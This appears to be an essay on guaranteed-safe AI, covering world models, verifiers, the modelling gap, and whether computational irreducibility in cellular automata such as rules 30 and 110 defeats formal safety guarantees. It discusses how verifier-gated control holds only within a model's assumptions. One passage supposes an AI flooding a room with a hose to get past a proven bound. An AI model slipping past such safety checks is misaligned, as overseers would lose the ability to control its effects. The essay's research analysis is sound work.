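# Computational irreducibility and unknown unknowns as objections to guaranteed-safe AI

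## What does a guarantee about an AI's effects on the world promise?

Guaranteed-safe AI (GS AI) is a family of approaches to AI safety that aim to give an AI system a quantitative safety guarantee of the kind that regulators expect for aircraft or nuclear plants. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) named and defined the family in a position paper, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They consider testing too weak a basis for such a guarantee. Testers can miss a failure, and a good test result carries over to actual use only if the conditions of use resemble those of the test.

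GS AI relies on three components instead of tests. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. The safety specification is a formal statement of which effects are acceptable. The verifier is a procedure that checks whether the specification holds in the world model. In the basic arrangement, an output takes effect only after the verifier has approved it, so the AI itself can remain a black box. Guarantees vary in strength. The verifier may prove that no violation can occur in the model, prove an upper limit on the probability of one, or only estimate that limit, with the estimate improving as computing time increases.

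### A tank with one valve

A tank holds 100 units of water and stands at 50. Between 0 and 4 units flow in every hour, and an open valve drains 5. An AI operates the valve. These figures are the world model, and the specification is that the tank never overflows. Suppose the AI proposes to leave the valve open. The verifier can prove in two lines that this is safe:

1. While the tank holds water, the level changes by at most 4 − 5 = −1 unit an hour, so it falls; once the tank is empty, the valve carries off whatever comes in.
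2. A level that starts at 50 and never rises never exceeds 50, so it never reaches 100.

If the AI proposed keeping the valve shut, the verifier would have to reject any period longer than 12.5 hours, because the 50 units of free space can fill in that time at 4 units an hour.

The proof uses only the upper limit of 4, so it covers every possible history of inflows without checking them individually. The model gives a range of inflows but no probabilities for particular values, such as 1 or 3. Dalrymple and colleagues allow for this in their formal definition, in which a world model takes a state and an action and returns a *set* of one or more probability distributions over what comes next.

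### Safe in the model, safe in the world

Suppose a builder connects a second pipe, so that 7 units an hour flow into the tank. Even with the valve open, the tank gains 2 units an hour and is full after 25 hours. The proof is still correct, but it assumes that the tank receives at most 4 units an hour, which is no longer true. Engineers distinguish verification, which shows that a statement holds inside the model, from validation, which shows that the model matches the part of the world they use it for.

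The formal definition of GS AI covers only verification. It describes a GS AI system as four items, none of which is the actual world: a policy (the rule the AI uses to choose actions based on its observations so far), a world model, a specification that assigns each pair of policy and model a number between 0 and 1, and a verifier that computes or estimates this number. The system qualifies if the verifier's result falls in a permissible range.

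The informal version, Definition 3.1, ties the guarantee to the world through three criteria. The specification should encode the risks that society is willing to accept, and the verifier should provide a quantitative guarantee with respect to the world model. The world model should cover "all potential future effects" of the AI and its environment that are relevant to the specification. If feasible, it should also over-approximate them, which means allowing for everything that can really happen and usually for more.

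Most of the dispute about GS AI concerns the criterion for the model. The criterion allows the model to omit irrelevant details. The tank model can ignore the colour of the tank and the temperature of the water, and Dalrymple and colleagues say expressly that a world model need not be complete. But somebody has to know which effects are relevant before anybody can check that the model includes them all. A verifier cannot identify those effects, because it works only with the model it is given.

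Proponents accept that their guarantees are conditional. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply by a co-author of the position paper to critics such as Andrew Dickson, grants that the guarantees are about a model and that no model represents the world perfectly. Proponents argue that a model can be accurate without being exact. "The inflow never exceeds 4" may be true even though it doesn't specify the inflow at noon tomorrow. The guarantee is then that the tank will not overflow *if* the inflow stays within its limit and the open valve drains 5. This is a substantive statement, and anyone who doubts it can see which assumption to challenge.

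*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) claimed more than this. It said that "physical, digital, and social systems can be precisely modeled as formal systems", and argued that even a superintelligent AI cannot do what is provably impossible. The point about proof is correct, and no AI, however intelligent, could refute the two lines above. But they rule out overflow only if the inflow stays within the assumed limit, and an AI trying to flood the room could use a hose without refuting the proof. Criticism that seriously weakens the claim about precise models of social systems may not affect the conditional version.

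### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of obtaining a world model on a scale from 0 to 5 by how much safety each would bring if it succeeded. The right-hand column below applies their scale to the tank.

| Level | What serves as the world model | For the tank |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing explicit; assumptions sit in the training data and the design | An AI trained on past valve settings |
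| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A neural network that predicts the level |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of probabilistic causal models, tested against models that people have made | A generator that ought to give the engineers' own model a fair probability |
| 3 | One or more probabilistic causal models that human experts have fully audited | Inflow and drainage equations that engineers have checked line by line |
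| 4 | Models formally verified as sound abstractions of fundamental physics | The same equations, with a proof that the physics of pipe and valve permits nothing outside them |
| 5 | No model; the specification must hold in every possible world | No overflow, whatever flows in |

The top of the scale is a specification that holds in every possible world. This is attainable when the specification concerns only the system's own outputs, such as that a program never issues a certain command. A guarantee about outcomes has to assume something about the world. For example, the tank's specification cannot hold in every possible world, because in some of them 7 units an hour arrive.

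Level 4 is the goal for physical systems. The position paper says the main obstacle is the immense computation needed to build and verify Level 4 models. It adds that even a perfect knowledge of physics would not be enough. Whether a molecule is toxic to people depends on facts about human cells, which have to be observed because nobody can deduce them from physical law.

Engineers already write world models by hand for aircraft controllers and self-driving cars, where they know or control the surroundings. The paper places such models at level 4 or 5. This rating looks generous, since writing "at most 4" into an equation doesn't prove anything about the pipe. For an AI that deals directly with human users, ecosystems or the world economy, the paper concedes that a model written entirely by hand may not be possible and turns to models that machines learn or write. It also allows one system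 to mix levels, with rigorous models of its own sensors and weaker ones of the society around it.

### The modelling gap

Researchers who verify neural networks often test their methods on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It has 45 small networks. Each takes five inputs, which *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) lists as the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. Each network chooses among five advisories, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn left or right.

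Most earlier work had checked properties of a single network, such as whether it commands a turn when an intruder approaches from straight ahead. Such checks do not show whether the aircraft collide, because that depends on how they move after the command. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, therefore added a world model. It describes the two aircraft by eight numbers, their positions and velocities, and makes generous assumptions: perfect sensors, instant compliance with every advisory, idealised turns, constant speeds and an intruder that flies in a straight line.

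Even so, the proof attempt failed. The search usually found a collision in less than a minute, and in one case the system steered its own aircraft back into the intruder's path. Bak and Tran could prove safety when they restricted that aircraft to speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, but only for a version of the system that rounds the measurements it receives. The proof required checking 3.7 million cases, which took about 32 minutes. People still want proofs because random testing can miss rare failures. For encounters in which the two aircraft start at different heights, 150 million random simulations found only about seven collisions, and none at the more extreme speeds where the systematic search had found one.

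By contrast, an AI that buys, hires and sets prices acts within the wider economy. Pichler, Diem and colleagues (2023), in *Building an alliance to map global supply networks*, count more than 300 million firms in the world economy and estimate that 13 billion supply links connect them. These figures leave out households, governments and the law. The modelling gap is the difference between the small, closed models used in verified engineering and a model adequate for open-ended AI action.

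The size of a system does not determine the size of the model it needs. The tank contains far more molecules than any model could track, yet one variable was enough to prove that it does not overflow, so comparing five inputs with 13 billion links is not quite fair. The more serious difference is that Bak and Tran could list everything their aircraft would meet, because they had stipulated it, whereas new firms, products and kinds of contract keep appearing in an economy. An economy is therefore an open world, an environment whose relevant objects, causes and events nobody can list in advance. No one has shown how to meet Definition 3.1's criterion for the model in an open world.

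Researchers describe such models as still to be built. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees as a research aim and notes that they "remain challenging to construct". *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) sets out a vision of agents that learn formally analysable models as they go, and cites early results in which researchers could measure the error of a learned abstraction.

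Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has meanwhile narrowed the focus of its £59m Safeguarded AI programme. The programme's page, *Safeguarded AI*, reports that the agency dropped a planned funding call for systems in which software controls physical processes, and put £22m into eight cybersecurity projects. In the programme's thesis, also titled *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann keeps energy grids and supply chains as later targets. For climate and macroeconomic models, she suggests that verifiers may have to check consistency instead of correctness, which is a much weaker guarantee, since a consistent model of an economy can still be wrong. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple attributes the change of course to the speed of AI progress rather than to a failure of modelling. That speed made him expect that general-purpose systems would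 soon supply many of the capabilities the programme had meant to develop itself.

### Not yet, too expensive, or never

"Nobody can build a good enough world model" can mean that building one is not yet possible, would cost too much, or is impossible in principle. Critics and defenders often switch between these meanings, though each needs different evidence.

Supporters and critics of guaranteed-safe (GS) AI agree that such a guarantee is not yet possible. The reply to critics says that today's verified systems are simpler than the ones GS AI would need, and that they take a great deal of labour to build. The claim that a guarantee is not yet possible holds only until somebody builds the required model.

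Claims about how much effort a proof takes are more durable, though a better method can overturn them. Ammann acknowledges that this effort has historically scaled poorly with system size. Yet Bak and Tran report that an earlier analysis of a simpler relative of ACAS Xu, at fixed speeds, took 227 processor-hours. Their own method handled the larger networks at the same speeds in about a minute on a machine with 128 virtual processors, or little more than two processor-hours. The two methods prove slightly different things, but a hundredfold reduction on a comparable problem is a reason to distrust any forecast that assumes proofs will always need as much computation as they do now.

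To show that a guarantee is impossible in principle, an argument must hold whatever tools or budget become available. A guarantee against overflow in every possible world is impossible in this sense, as one counterexample shows. People disagree about whether useful guarantees in the open world are similarly impossible. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves say the world may be so complex, for instance because of chaotic dynamics, that a sufficiently accurate model is infeasible even in principle.

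### Where the objections strike

The arguments for impossibility attack the guarantee at different points, and the tank is enough to tell them apart.

One objection is that even if the model is right, nobody can compute its consequences. The inflow might follow an exact, fully known rule that is so intricate that nobody can derive an upper limit from it. To learn whether the tank overflows within ten thousand hours, the verifier might then have to run the rule for all ten thousand. A process is computationally irreducible if its later states cannot be found in substantially fewer steps than the process itself takes. The two-line proof avoided this problem because it needed only an upper limit on the inflow, not a prediction of it.

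Another objection is that the model may omit a cause that nobody anticipated, an unknown unknown. Here the calculation is easy and correct, but the equations have no term for the builder's second pipe. The verifier cannot detect the omission, because nothing in a valid proof shows that a variable is missing.

The objection from validation applies even to a model that happens to be true and complete. Suppose the inflow really never exceeds 4, and the operator has a year of readings that peak at 3.8. Those readings are consistent with a limit of 4, but also with a storm next spring that brings 7. The guarantee is sound, but the operator doesn't have adequate grounds for relying on it.

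An answer to one of these objections may not answer the others. A faster computer would not have revealed the second pipe, and finding that pipe is no reason to believe there isn't a third.

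## What is computational irreducibility, and how much of it is proved?

Most work on computational irreducibility starts from elementary cellular automata, which are simple enough to run with pencil and paper. An elementary cellular automaton is an endless row of cells, each holding a 0 or a 1. At each step, every cell's new value depends only on its own old value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can hold eight combinations, and a rule assigns a 0 or a 1 to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. A rule's number is its eight outputs, listed from the output for 111 down to the output for 000 and read in binary. The outputs of rule 30 are 00011110, which is binary for 30.

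The physicist Stephen Wolfram ran these rules on a computer in the early 1980s. Most produced simple patterns, as he had expected of simple rules, but rule 30 and a few others produced patterns that looked random. In a 1985 paper, *Undecidability and intractability in theoretical physics*, he conjectured that most systems have no shortcut to a later state, so finding that state requires tracing the steps in between. He built his book *A New Kind of Science* (2002) around such findings.

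Rules 90 and 30 show what is at stake. Both start here from a single 1.

| Step | Rule 90 | Rule 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | `000010000` | `000010000` |
| 1 | `000101000` | `000111000` |
| 2 | `001000100` | `001100100` |
| 3 | `010101010` | `011011110` |
| 4 | `100000001` | `110010001` |

### Rule 90 has a shortcut

Under rule 90, a cell becomes the sum of its two neighbours modulo 2, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Each number inside Pascal's triangle is likewise the sum of the two above it, so the pattern is Pascal's triangle with every even number replaced by 0 and every odd number by 1. After t steps, the cell x places to the right of the centre holds the binomial coefficient C(t, k) modulo 2, where k = (t + x)/2. If t + x is odd, the cell holds 0.

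A nineteenth-century theorem by Édouard Lucas makes this quick to evaluate: C(t, k) is odd exactly when k, written in binary, has a 1 only in places where t has one too. Take the cell 24 places to the left of the centre after 1,000 steps:

1. Here t = 1000 and x = −24, so k = 976/2 = 488.
2. In binary, 1000 is 1111101000 and 488 is 0111101000.
3. Every 1 in the second number stands in the same place as a 1 in the first, so the coefficient is odd and the cell holds a 1.

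That took ten digit comparisons. Running the rule for 1,000 steps takes about a million cell updates, because the pattern gets two cells wider at every step.

A related shortcut works from any starting row. After two steps of rule 90, a cell holds the sum of the original values two places to its left and right, because the middle value is added twice and cancels. Four steps likewise equal one step with neighbours four places away, and so on for every power of 2. Since 1,000 = 512 + 256 + 128 + 64 + 32 + 8, the row after 1,000 steps can be computed in six jumps.

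### Rule 30 has none that anyone knows of

If p, q and r are the old values of the left neighbour, the cell and the right neighbour, the cell's new value under rule 30 is p + q + r + qr, modulo 2. Without the product qr this would be rule 150, which has shortcuts much like those of rule 90. The product prevents the cancellation that allows those shortcuts, and Wolfram reports in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* (2019) that the formulas for successive steps keep getting more complicated.

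He offered $30,000 in prizes for answers to three questions about the centre column, which begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1. Does it ever start repeating? Do 0s and 1s occur equally often in the long run? Does finding the nth value take at least on the order of n units of computation?

All three questions still appear to be open. *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* (Condrey, 2026), a preprint from September, proves that no column of the pattern ever settles on a constant value. This rules out a repeating cycle of length one, but Condrey says that every longer cycle remains possible. Another preprint from the same month, *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026), states that its methods do not answer the prize questions, but it does rule out some very simple shortcuts. In rule 150, the column next to the centre depends only on whether the binary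 form of n ends in an even or odd number of 0s, which a machine with a few internal states can check. A similar machine for rule 30's centre column, reading the digits of n from last to first, would need at least 8,191 states.

On the second question, the first billion values contain 500,025,038 ones, which is very close to half. *Symmetric Nonlinear Cellular Automata as Algebraic References for Rule 30* (2026) proves that each cell is equally likely to be 0 or 1 if coin flips decide the starting row, but notes that the proof does not cover the single-cell start. The same argument applies to rule 90, which has a shortcut, so it cannot show that rule 30 lacks one.

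The third question comes closest to irreducibility. Direct simulation takes about n² cell updates to reach the nth value. A method that took n^1.5 steps would be a shortcut but would not settle the question, and Wolfram calls the threshold of n somewhat arbitrary.

The evidence against a shortcut is that people have looked for one and failed. Wolfram tried statistical tests, data compression and neural networks on the centre column without finding any regularity, and for years his company's software used rule 30 to generate random numbers. This is decent evidence, but he also gives reasons for caution. He found one automaton, with four colours instead of two, whose centre column looks random for 251 steps and then stays constant for at least a million. And in 1995 Simon Plouffe found a way to compute the nth digit of π without computing all the earlier ones, which mathematicians had assumed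 was impossible.

### Why it is hard to define

Informally, a process is computationally irreducible if the only way to reach its nth state is to go through all the earlier ones. Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, point out that this definition is too strict. A program could compute a slightly altered version of every state and correct the alteration at the end. It would avoid the true earlier states without being a shortcut.

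Defining irreducibility by speed alone has other problems. The fastest program for any single state just prints a stored answer, so irreducibility has to be a claim about one program that works for every n. It also can't concern constant factors, since by a standard theorem, a suitably redesigned machine can speed up practically any computation by any fixed factor. Speed depends on the type of machine too. Checking whether a word of length n reads the same backwards takes on the order of n² steps on a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) with one tape, but only about n steps with two.

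Zwirn and Delahaye also want to keep the idea that a predictor must follow roughly the same path as the system, which speed alone doesn't capture. For example, Plouffe's method computes the nth digit of π without computing the earlier ones, but it still takes at least on the order of n steps. Their definition is as follows.

1. Consider the fastest program that lists all the states in order, and let T(n) be the time it takes to reach state n. Its average cost per state is T(n)/n.
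2. Call another program an *approximation* of this one if, on its way to state n, it produces in order some data for each earlier state, and a single fixed procedure can turn each piece of data into the true state at a cost that becomes negligible next to T(n)/n as n grows.
3. The system is computationally irreducible if every program that computes the nth state for all n is such an approximation.

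One can then prove that no program can predict an irreducible system much faster than by computing every state in order. By definition, any program that predicts the system produces data about each state along the way, and that data can be converted into the state itself as it appears. The converted program lists all the states in order, so it needs at least T(n) steps, up to a constant factor. The conversions add a negligible amount to that total, so the original program must take about as long.

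The theorem is about what follows if a system is irreducible. Zwirn and Delahaye do not prove that any particular system is, and they leave this as an open problem, with rule 30, rule 110 and the sequence of prime numbers among the candidates. Another candidate, the powers of 2 in ordinary decimal notation, looks doubtful. Repeated squaring reaches 2¹⁰⁰⁰ in about 14 multiplications without computing most of the powers in between, and with fast methods for multiplying long numbers this is faster than doubling 999 times. Specialists listed this candidate despite such a familiar shortcut, so the absence of a known shortcut for the others is somewhat weaker evidence that none exists.

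Proofs are scarce because irreducibility is a claim about all possible programs, including those nobody has thought of. Computer scientists call such claims lower bounds, and they can rarely prove strong ones for specific problems. Wolfram notes that almost all known lower bounds come down to facts like a program needing time to read its input.

### What mathematicians have proved about rule 110

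The strongest results concern a different rule, rule 110. Matthew Cook proved in a 2004 paper that it is universal, meaning that it can carry out any computation a computer can if given a suitable starting row. He did this by combining small moving patterns, which rule 110 produces in abundance, to form the parts of a machine already known to be universal.

Because rule 110 is universal, no general method can answer some questions about it, such as whether a given pattern will ever appear. But this does not imply that rule 110 is hard to predict from a given starting row. A row of 0s, for example, stays a row of 0s forever. Wolfram likewise notes that universality in general establishes only that certain starting rows exist, and does not determine how long a particular result takes to compute.

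Cook's construction could also take exponentially more steps than the ordinary computer it imitated, so the difficulty of the computer's task need not carry over to predicting rule 110. Turlough Neary and Damien Woods showed in *P-completeness of Cellular Automaton Rule 110* (2006) that rule 110 can imitate a computer with at most a polynomial slowdown. Predicting t steps of rule 110 is therefore P-complete. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in time bounded by some power of the input size, and a problem in P is P-complete if every other problem in P can be translated into it with little computation.

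Some problems in P become very fast when many processors share the work, and theorists call the class of such problems NC. Predicting rule 90 is in NC. Most theorists believe that P contains problems outside NC, but nobody has proved it. If they are right, no shortcut that uses many processors can jump far ahead in rule 110 from every starting row.

One weaker conclusion needs no such assumption. It follows from the time hierarchy theorem, which states that more computing time makes more problems solvable, and which Zwirn and Delahaye use to show that a universal machine cannot be sped up much on every input. If rule 110 had a method as good as rule 90's, the work would grow only with the length of the starting row's description and the number of digits in t. Because rule 110 can simulate other computers efficiently, the method would compress exponentially long computations into short ones,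 which contradicts the theorem. Rule 110 therefore has no shortcut as good as rule 90's that works for every starting row. A smaller speedup, such as from t² updates to t^1.5, remains possible, as does a perfect shortcut for any particular starting row, including the row with a single 1.

### Three things that irreducibility is not

Undecidability means that no algorithm gives the right answer in every case. It arises for questions without a time limit, such as whether a pattern will *ever* appear. The state of an irreducible system after a stated number of steps can always be computed by running the system. Whether the tank overflows within ten thousand hours is therefore decidable, however complicated the inflow's rules are.

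Chaos means that small errors in the starting state grow. Changing one cell of rule 90's starting row causes differences that spread outwards by one cell per step in each direction. The shortcut also works for the altered row, so rule 90 is sensitive to its starting state but not irreducible. Forecasts of a chaotic system fail because measurements are never perfect, but irreducibility would slow even a forecaster who knew the starting state and the rule exactly.

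An irreducible computation can still be quick to run. Wolfram's desktop computer produced 100,000 values of rule 30's centre column in less than 0.4 seconds. If the tank's inflow followed rule 30 with one step an hour, the same computer could work through the next ten thousand hours almost instantly, without skipping any steps, because it performs each one much faster than the tank does. A calculation that has a shortcut may still take too much computation for anyone to carry out.

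### From automata to the weather

Wolfram's Principle of Computational Equivalence links these small automata to the world at large. His essay *A New Kind of Science: A 15-Year View* treats every process, in nature or in a machine, as a computation, and states that "above an extremely low threshold, all processes correspond to computations of equivalent sophistication". Rule 30, a hurricane and a human brain would then be equally sophisticated as computations. Wolfram derives irreducibility from this principle, arguing that if rule 30 computes at the same level as our brains and our mathematics, we can't use them to predict its behavior faster than it unfolds.

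The main argument for the principle is that very simple systems can be universal. Rule 110, one of only 256 rules, is universal, and in 2007 a Turing machine with two states and three colours was shown to be universal too. Noronha (2026), in *A repeating sequence of simple rules creates a universal computer*, reproduces rule 110 by alternating three rules along the row, each trivial by itself, and finds that random starting rows fall into this behaviour more than 90% of the time. If systems this simple can be universal, many natural systems may be too. The history of physics offers some support, since the motion of two bodies under gravity has an exact solution but nobody has found a comparable formula for three.

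Machine learning experiments give some support to the same conclusion. The Wolfram Institute's *Can AI Solve Science?* describes a neural network of about 800,000 parameters, trained on 32 million examples of a cellular automaton's evolution. The network predicted the simple stretches correctly but the complicated ones only roughly. One network's failure is only weak evidence that no shortcut exists.

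Wolfram concedes that the principle "might not be true." One difficulty is that mathematics contains intermediate levels of computational difficulty. In the 1950s Richard Friedberg and Albert Muchnik independently constructed problems that no algorithm can solve but that are strictly easier than the halting problem. Defenders can answer that these constructions are artificial and that nobody has found one in nature. That is a fair reply, but it makes the principle an empirical generalisation instead of a law.

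The more damaging objection, to my mind the decisive one for safety arguments, would apply even if the principle were true.

Systems that can compute the same things may still differ in speed. For example, a computer that finds a high power of 2 by repeated squaring finishes long before an identical computer that keeps doubling. Showing that systems are equivalent in what they can compute therefore doesn't settle whether there is a faster way to get a given system's result, so irreducibility does not follow from the principle without a further argument.

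Applying the idea to weather, ecosystems or societies is a further step. In his anniversary essay, Wolfram says the weather "might be computationally irreducible", but he says outright that irreducibility will limit what anyone can control in economics. Wolfram (2026), in *Endless Forms Most Beautiful and Most Wonderful*, extends the idea to biology and natural selection. But the formal definition applies to an exact rule that generates an endless sequence of exact states, and nobody has written down such a rule for an economy or made clear what its states would be. The weather is a different sequence depending on whether one tracks molecules, parcels of air or daily maximum temperatures, and *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (2013) cites findings that irreducibility seems to depend on how one represents a problem. Physical law permits universal computation, since people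 build computers out of matter. The claim that a thunderstorm performs such computation is a conjecture, and the same claim is still unproved after forty years for rule 30, which is far easier to analyse.

Even a truly irreducible system would be predictable in some respects. The Wolfram Institute essay holds that such systems always contain infinitely many "pockets of computational reducibility", meaning aspects that a limited amount of computation can settle. Rule 30 has one at its left edge. In the table, every row after the first has two 1s immediately after the leading 0s. We can prove that this continues for ever without knowing the centre column. The cell just outside the pattern has 0, 0, 1 above it, so it becomes 1. The cell to its right has 0 and 1 as the first two of the three cells above it, so it becomes 1 as well.

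## Does irreducibility make safety guarantees impossible?

Wolfram has drawn conclusions about AI from irreducibility for at least ten years. In *A Short Talk on AI Ethics* (2016), he told a conference of philosophers that "given any set of laws or constraints, there'll always be 'unintended consequences'", and that theory offers no way around this. He also told the interviewer Joe Walker, in remarks reproduced in *Steven Wolfram on AI Alignment*, that someone who writes a system of laws for AIs still won't know everything that will happen. His fullest treatment is *Towards a Theory of Bugs*, a July 2026 essay on why programs do things that their programmers did not expect. These texts are not about GS AI, but a safety specification is a constraint, so if constraints can never rule out harmful surprises, GS AI cannot work.

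Wolfram does not set the argument out in steps. Assembled from the three texts, it runs roughly as follows.

1. A program is worth running only if nobody can foresee everything it will do. Otherwise one could write down the answer straight away.
2. Programs that nobody can fully foresee tend to be computationally irreducible, so that only running them shows what they do.
3. A useful AI is a program of this kind.
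4. Any set of constraints is finite, and no finite summary covers everything that an irreducible process does.
5. Whatever constraints people impose, the AI will therefore do something that they did not foresee.
6. Something that nobody foresaw may be harmful.
7. So no set of constraints can guarantee that the AI is safe.

The opening premise is doubtful, since a payroll program does nothing surprising and still saves a lot of work. Even if everything up to step 5 is true, the conclusion does not follow.

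### From unforeseen to unsafe

According to step 5, any list of facts about the AI leaves some question unsettled. The conclusion requires the much stronger claim that no list can settle whether the AI is safe. That does not follow from step 5, because the question a list leaves unsettled may not be the question of safety.

In the essay on bugs, Wolfram comes close to granting this, and his claim is much weaker than the one in the talk. He writes that if the property one wants falls into one of an irreducible system's predictable "pockets", one may be able to know that the program has no bugs in that respect. He adds that in practice the property may or may not fall into one.

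In the talk, Wolfram supports the stronger claim with an analogy from logic. Any finite set of axioms meant to describe only the ordinary whole numbers also admits stranger number systems with extra members. Wolfram takes this as a sign that constraints always allow something unintended. But the stranger systems still obey every theorem that follows from the axioms. If the axioms prove that a + b = b + a, the extra numbers obey that law too. A safety guarantee likewise needs only the proven property to hold in every system the constraints allow, including the unintended ones.

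Most of the evidence in the bugs essay is about testing. For example, one small Turing machine adds 1 to every input up to 62 but turns 63 into 72. An engineer who tested only the first sixty inputs would have found no error. This is a good reason to distrust tests, as Dalrymple and colleagues do.

Wolfram shows an automated proof, by induction, that a different machine correctly adds 1 to every number. But he concludes that proving gives no "fundamental advantage" over running the machine, because either may take unlimited effort. He is right that a search for a proof may never end, but a completed proof covers every input, which no number of test runs can do.

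"Unintended consequences" can also mean the terrible things an AI might do while respecting every constraint, because the constraints did not capture what people cared about. Young (2025) argues from information theory in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that any specification of "harm" is necessarily incomplete. Großmann (2026) doubts in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that verifying a property of one AI could ever guarantee safety, since harm can emerge from the interaction of many people and machines.

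Both may well be right, but their objections concern the specification or how much of the world the model covers. These objections would stand even if every process in nature could be predicted without simulating each step. Young's remedy is to use physically enforced bounds that do not depend on the state of the software. For the tank, one such bound could be an overflow pipe wide enough to carry off the whole inflow.

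### Guarantees about a universal automaton

If irreducible systems had no provable properties, it would be correct to infer that unforeseen behaviour cannot be guaranteed. Rule 110 is a good test because it is universal. Under this rule, a 0 becomes 1 if the cell to its right is 1, a 1 becomes 0 if both its neighbours are 1, and all other cells keep their values (Cook, 2009, *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation*).

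In every elementary automaton, influence travels at most one cell per step, because a cell's new value depends only on its current value and those of its two neighbours. If two starting rows differ in a single cell, after t steps they can differ only within t places of it. A cell 1,000 places away is therefore guaranteed to be unaffected for 999 steps, whatever the rest of the row contains.

Rule 110 allows a guarantee without a time limit. Here is its pattern from a single 1:

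| Step | Rule 110 |
|---|---|
| 0 | `000001000` |
| 1 | `000011000` |
| 2 | `000111000` |
| 3 | `001101000` |
| 4 | `011111000` |
| 5 | `110001000` |

The pattern grows to the left at full speed and never to the right. The same is true of any starting row with finitely many 1s. The edge is the position of the last 1.

1. At the start, every cell to the right of the edge is 0.
2. Suppose this is true at some step. Each of those cells is a 0 with a 0 on its right, and rule 110 turns a 0 into a 1 only if the cell on its right is 1. (In the rule's table, 100 and 000 both give 0.) So they are all still 0 at the next step.
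3. They therefore stay 0 for ever.

This proof uses only two of the rule's eight entries and covers infinitely many starting patterns for all time. Even with the proof, the only known way to find the pattern after a million steps is to work through every step.

A defender of Wolfram could object that a blank background makes things too easy. The starting row of Cook's universal computer has its data between two different repeating patterns, so it is not a finite pattern. According to *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025), the pattern on the right represents the program's list of instructions, and the one on the left is an endless supply of small structures that move right, towards the data. The proof does not apply to this row because 1s go on for ever in both directions, leaving no edge.

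The speed limit still applies, and so does another guarantee. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004), note that rule 110 never generates the sequence 01010, so the sequence can appear only in the starting row. To see why, suppose five neighbouring cells b, c, d, e and f become 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, and let g be the cell to the right of f.

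1. Rule 110 gives 0 only for 111, 100 and 000, so a cell that becomes 0 must have had the same value as its right neighbour. Hence b = c, d = e and f = g.
2. Because c becomes 1, the cells b, c and d were not all equal, so d differed from c.
3. Because d becomes 0, the cells c, d and e must have been 100.
4. Because e becomes 1 although d and e were 0, f must have been 1, and so must g.
5. But then e, f and g were 011, which gives 1, whereas f was supposed to become 0.

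This proof settles the question for 01010 in five short steps. It makes no assumption about the background, so it covers every starting row, including those on which rule 110 acts as a universal computer. Other sequences cannot all be settled this way. Cook describes a way to translate any Turing machine into a starting row that eventually produces 01101001101000 if and only if the machine halts. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can tell, for every machine, whether it halts, so no algorithm can tell, for every starting row, whether those fourteen digits will ever appear.

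### Inductive invariants

The argument about the edge has a standard form in program verification, which uses an inductive invariant. This is a statement that is true at the start and that remains true after any step if it was true before that step, so it is true at every step. If the invariant implies the safety specification, this proves that the program meets the specification. The verifier has to check only a single step, but from every state that the invariant allows.

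The specification often can't serve as the invariant. Suppose it requires that the cell five places beyond the edge never switches on. That cell being 0 now doesn't determine its next value, because its right neighbour might be 1. The proof works only for the stronger statement that *all* cells beyond the edge are 0, which someone has to find.

Designers can also use invariants to limit the effects of an unpredictable component. Suppose an AI chooses the valve setting every hour, but a simple override opens the valve whenever the level is above 90. If the level is 90 or less, it can rise by at most 4 in an hour, to 94. If it is above 90, it falls because the valve is open. "The level is at most 94" is therefore an inductive invariant. It holds whether the AI's choices come from rule 30, a neural network or a malicious operator, so nobody needs to predict them.

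Wolfram himself gives an argument of this kind. One of his three-colour automata is meant to turn a block of n cells into a block of 2n. It takes about 9n steps to settle, with fluctuations that look random, and these figures alone don't rule out that some large block would keep it from ever settling. Looking at the whole pattern, he saw that the white "rind" around it either stays in place or moves left, so the pattern can never expand. He also showed that the activity inside cannot die out and leave the rind behind. The automaton therefore always settles on the right answer. For a similar automaton, he checked blocks up to n = 100,000 and found no errors, but he had no proof that it always works.

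### Predicting less than everything

Physicists seldom want the exact state of every particle, and Israeli and Goldenfeld asked whether complicated automata become predictable to somebody who wants less detail. They used coarse-graining, which replaces a detailed description by one with fewer variables that still follows rules of its own. Their procedure was this:

1. Divide the row into blocks of N cells, and run the original rule N steps at a time.
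2. Assign each possible block a coarse value, letting different blocks share the same value.
3. Check whether a block's next coarse value depends only on the present coarse values of that block and its two neighbours. If so, the coarse values form an automaton with its own rule. If not, try another block size or another assignment.

Rule 146, for example, produces patterns that look random. Israeli and Goldenfeld divided the cells into blocks of three and assigned each block a coarse value of 1 only if all three cells were 1. The coarse values follow rule 128, under which a cell is 1 only if it and both its neighbours were 1 on the previous step. A run of eleven coarse 1s loses one at each end per coarse step and disappears after six coarse steps, or 18 ordinary ones, regardless of the finer pattern around it.

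Israeli and Goldenfeld tried to coarse-grain all 256 elementary cellular automata and succeeded with 240, including Rule 110, which is universal. A universal system can therefore have a predictable coarse description, which refutes the claim that irreducibility excludes all prediction.

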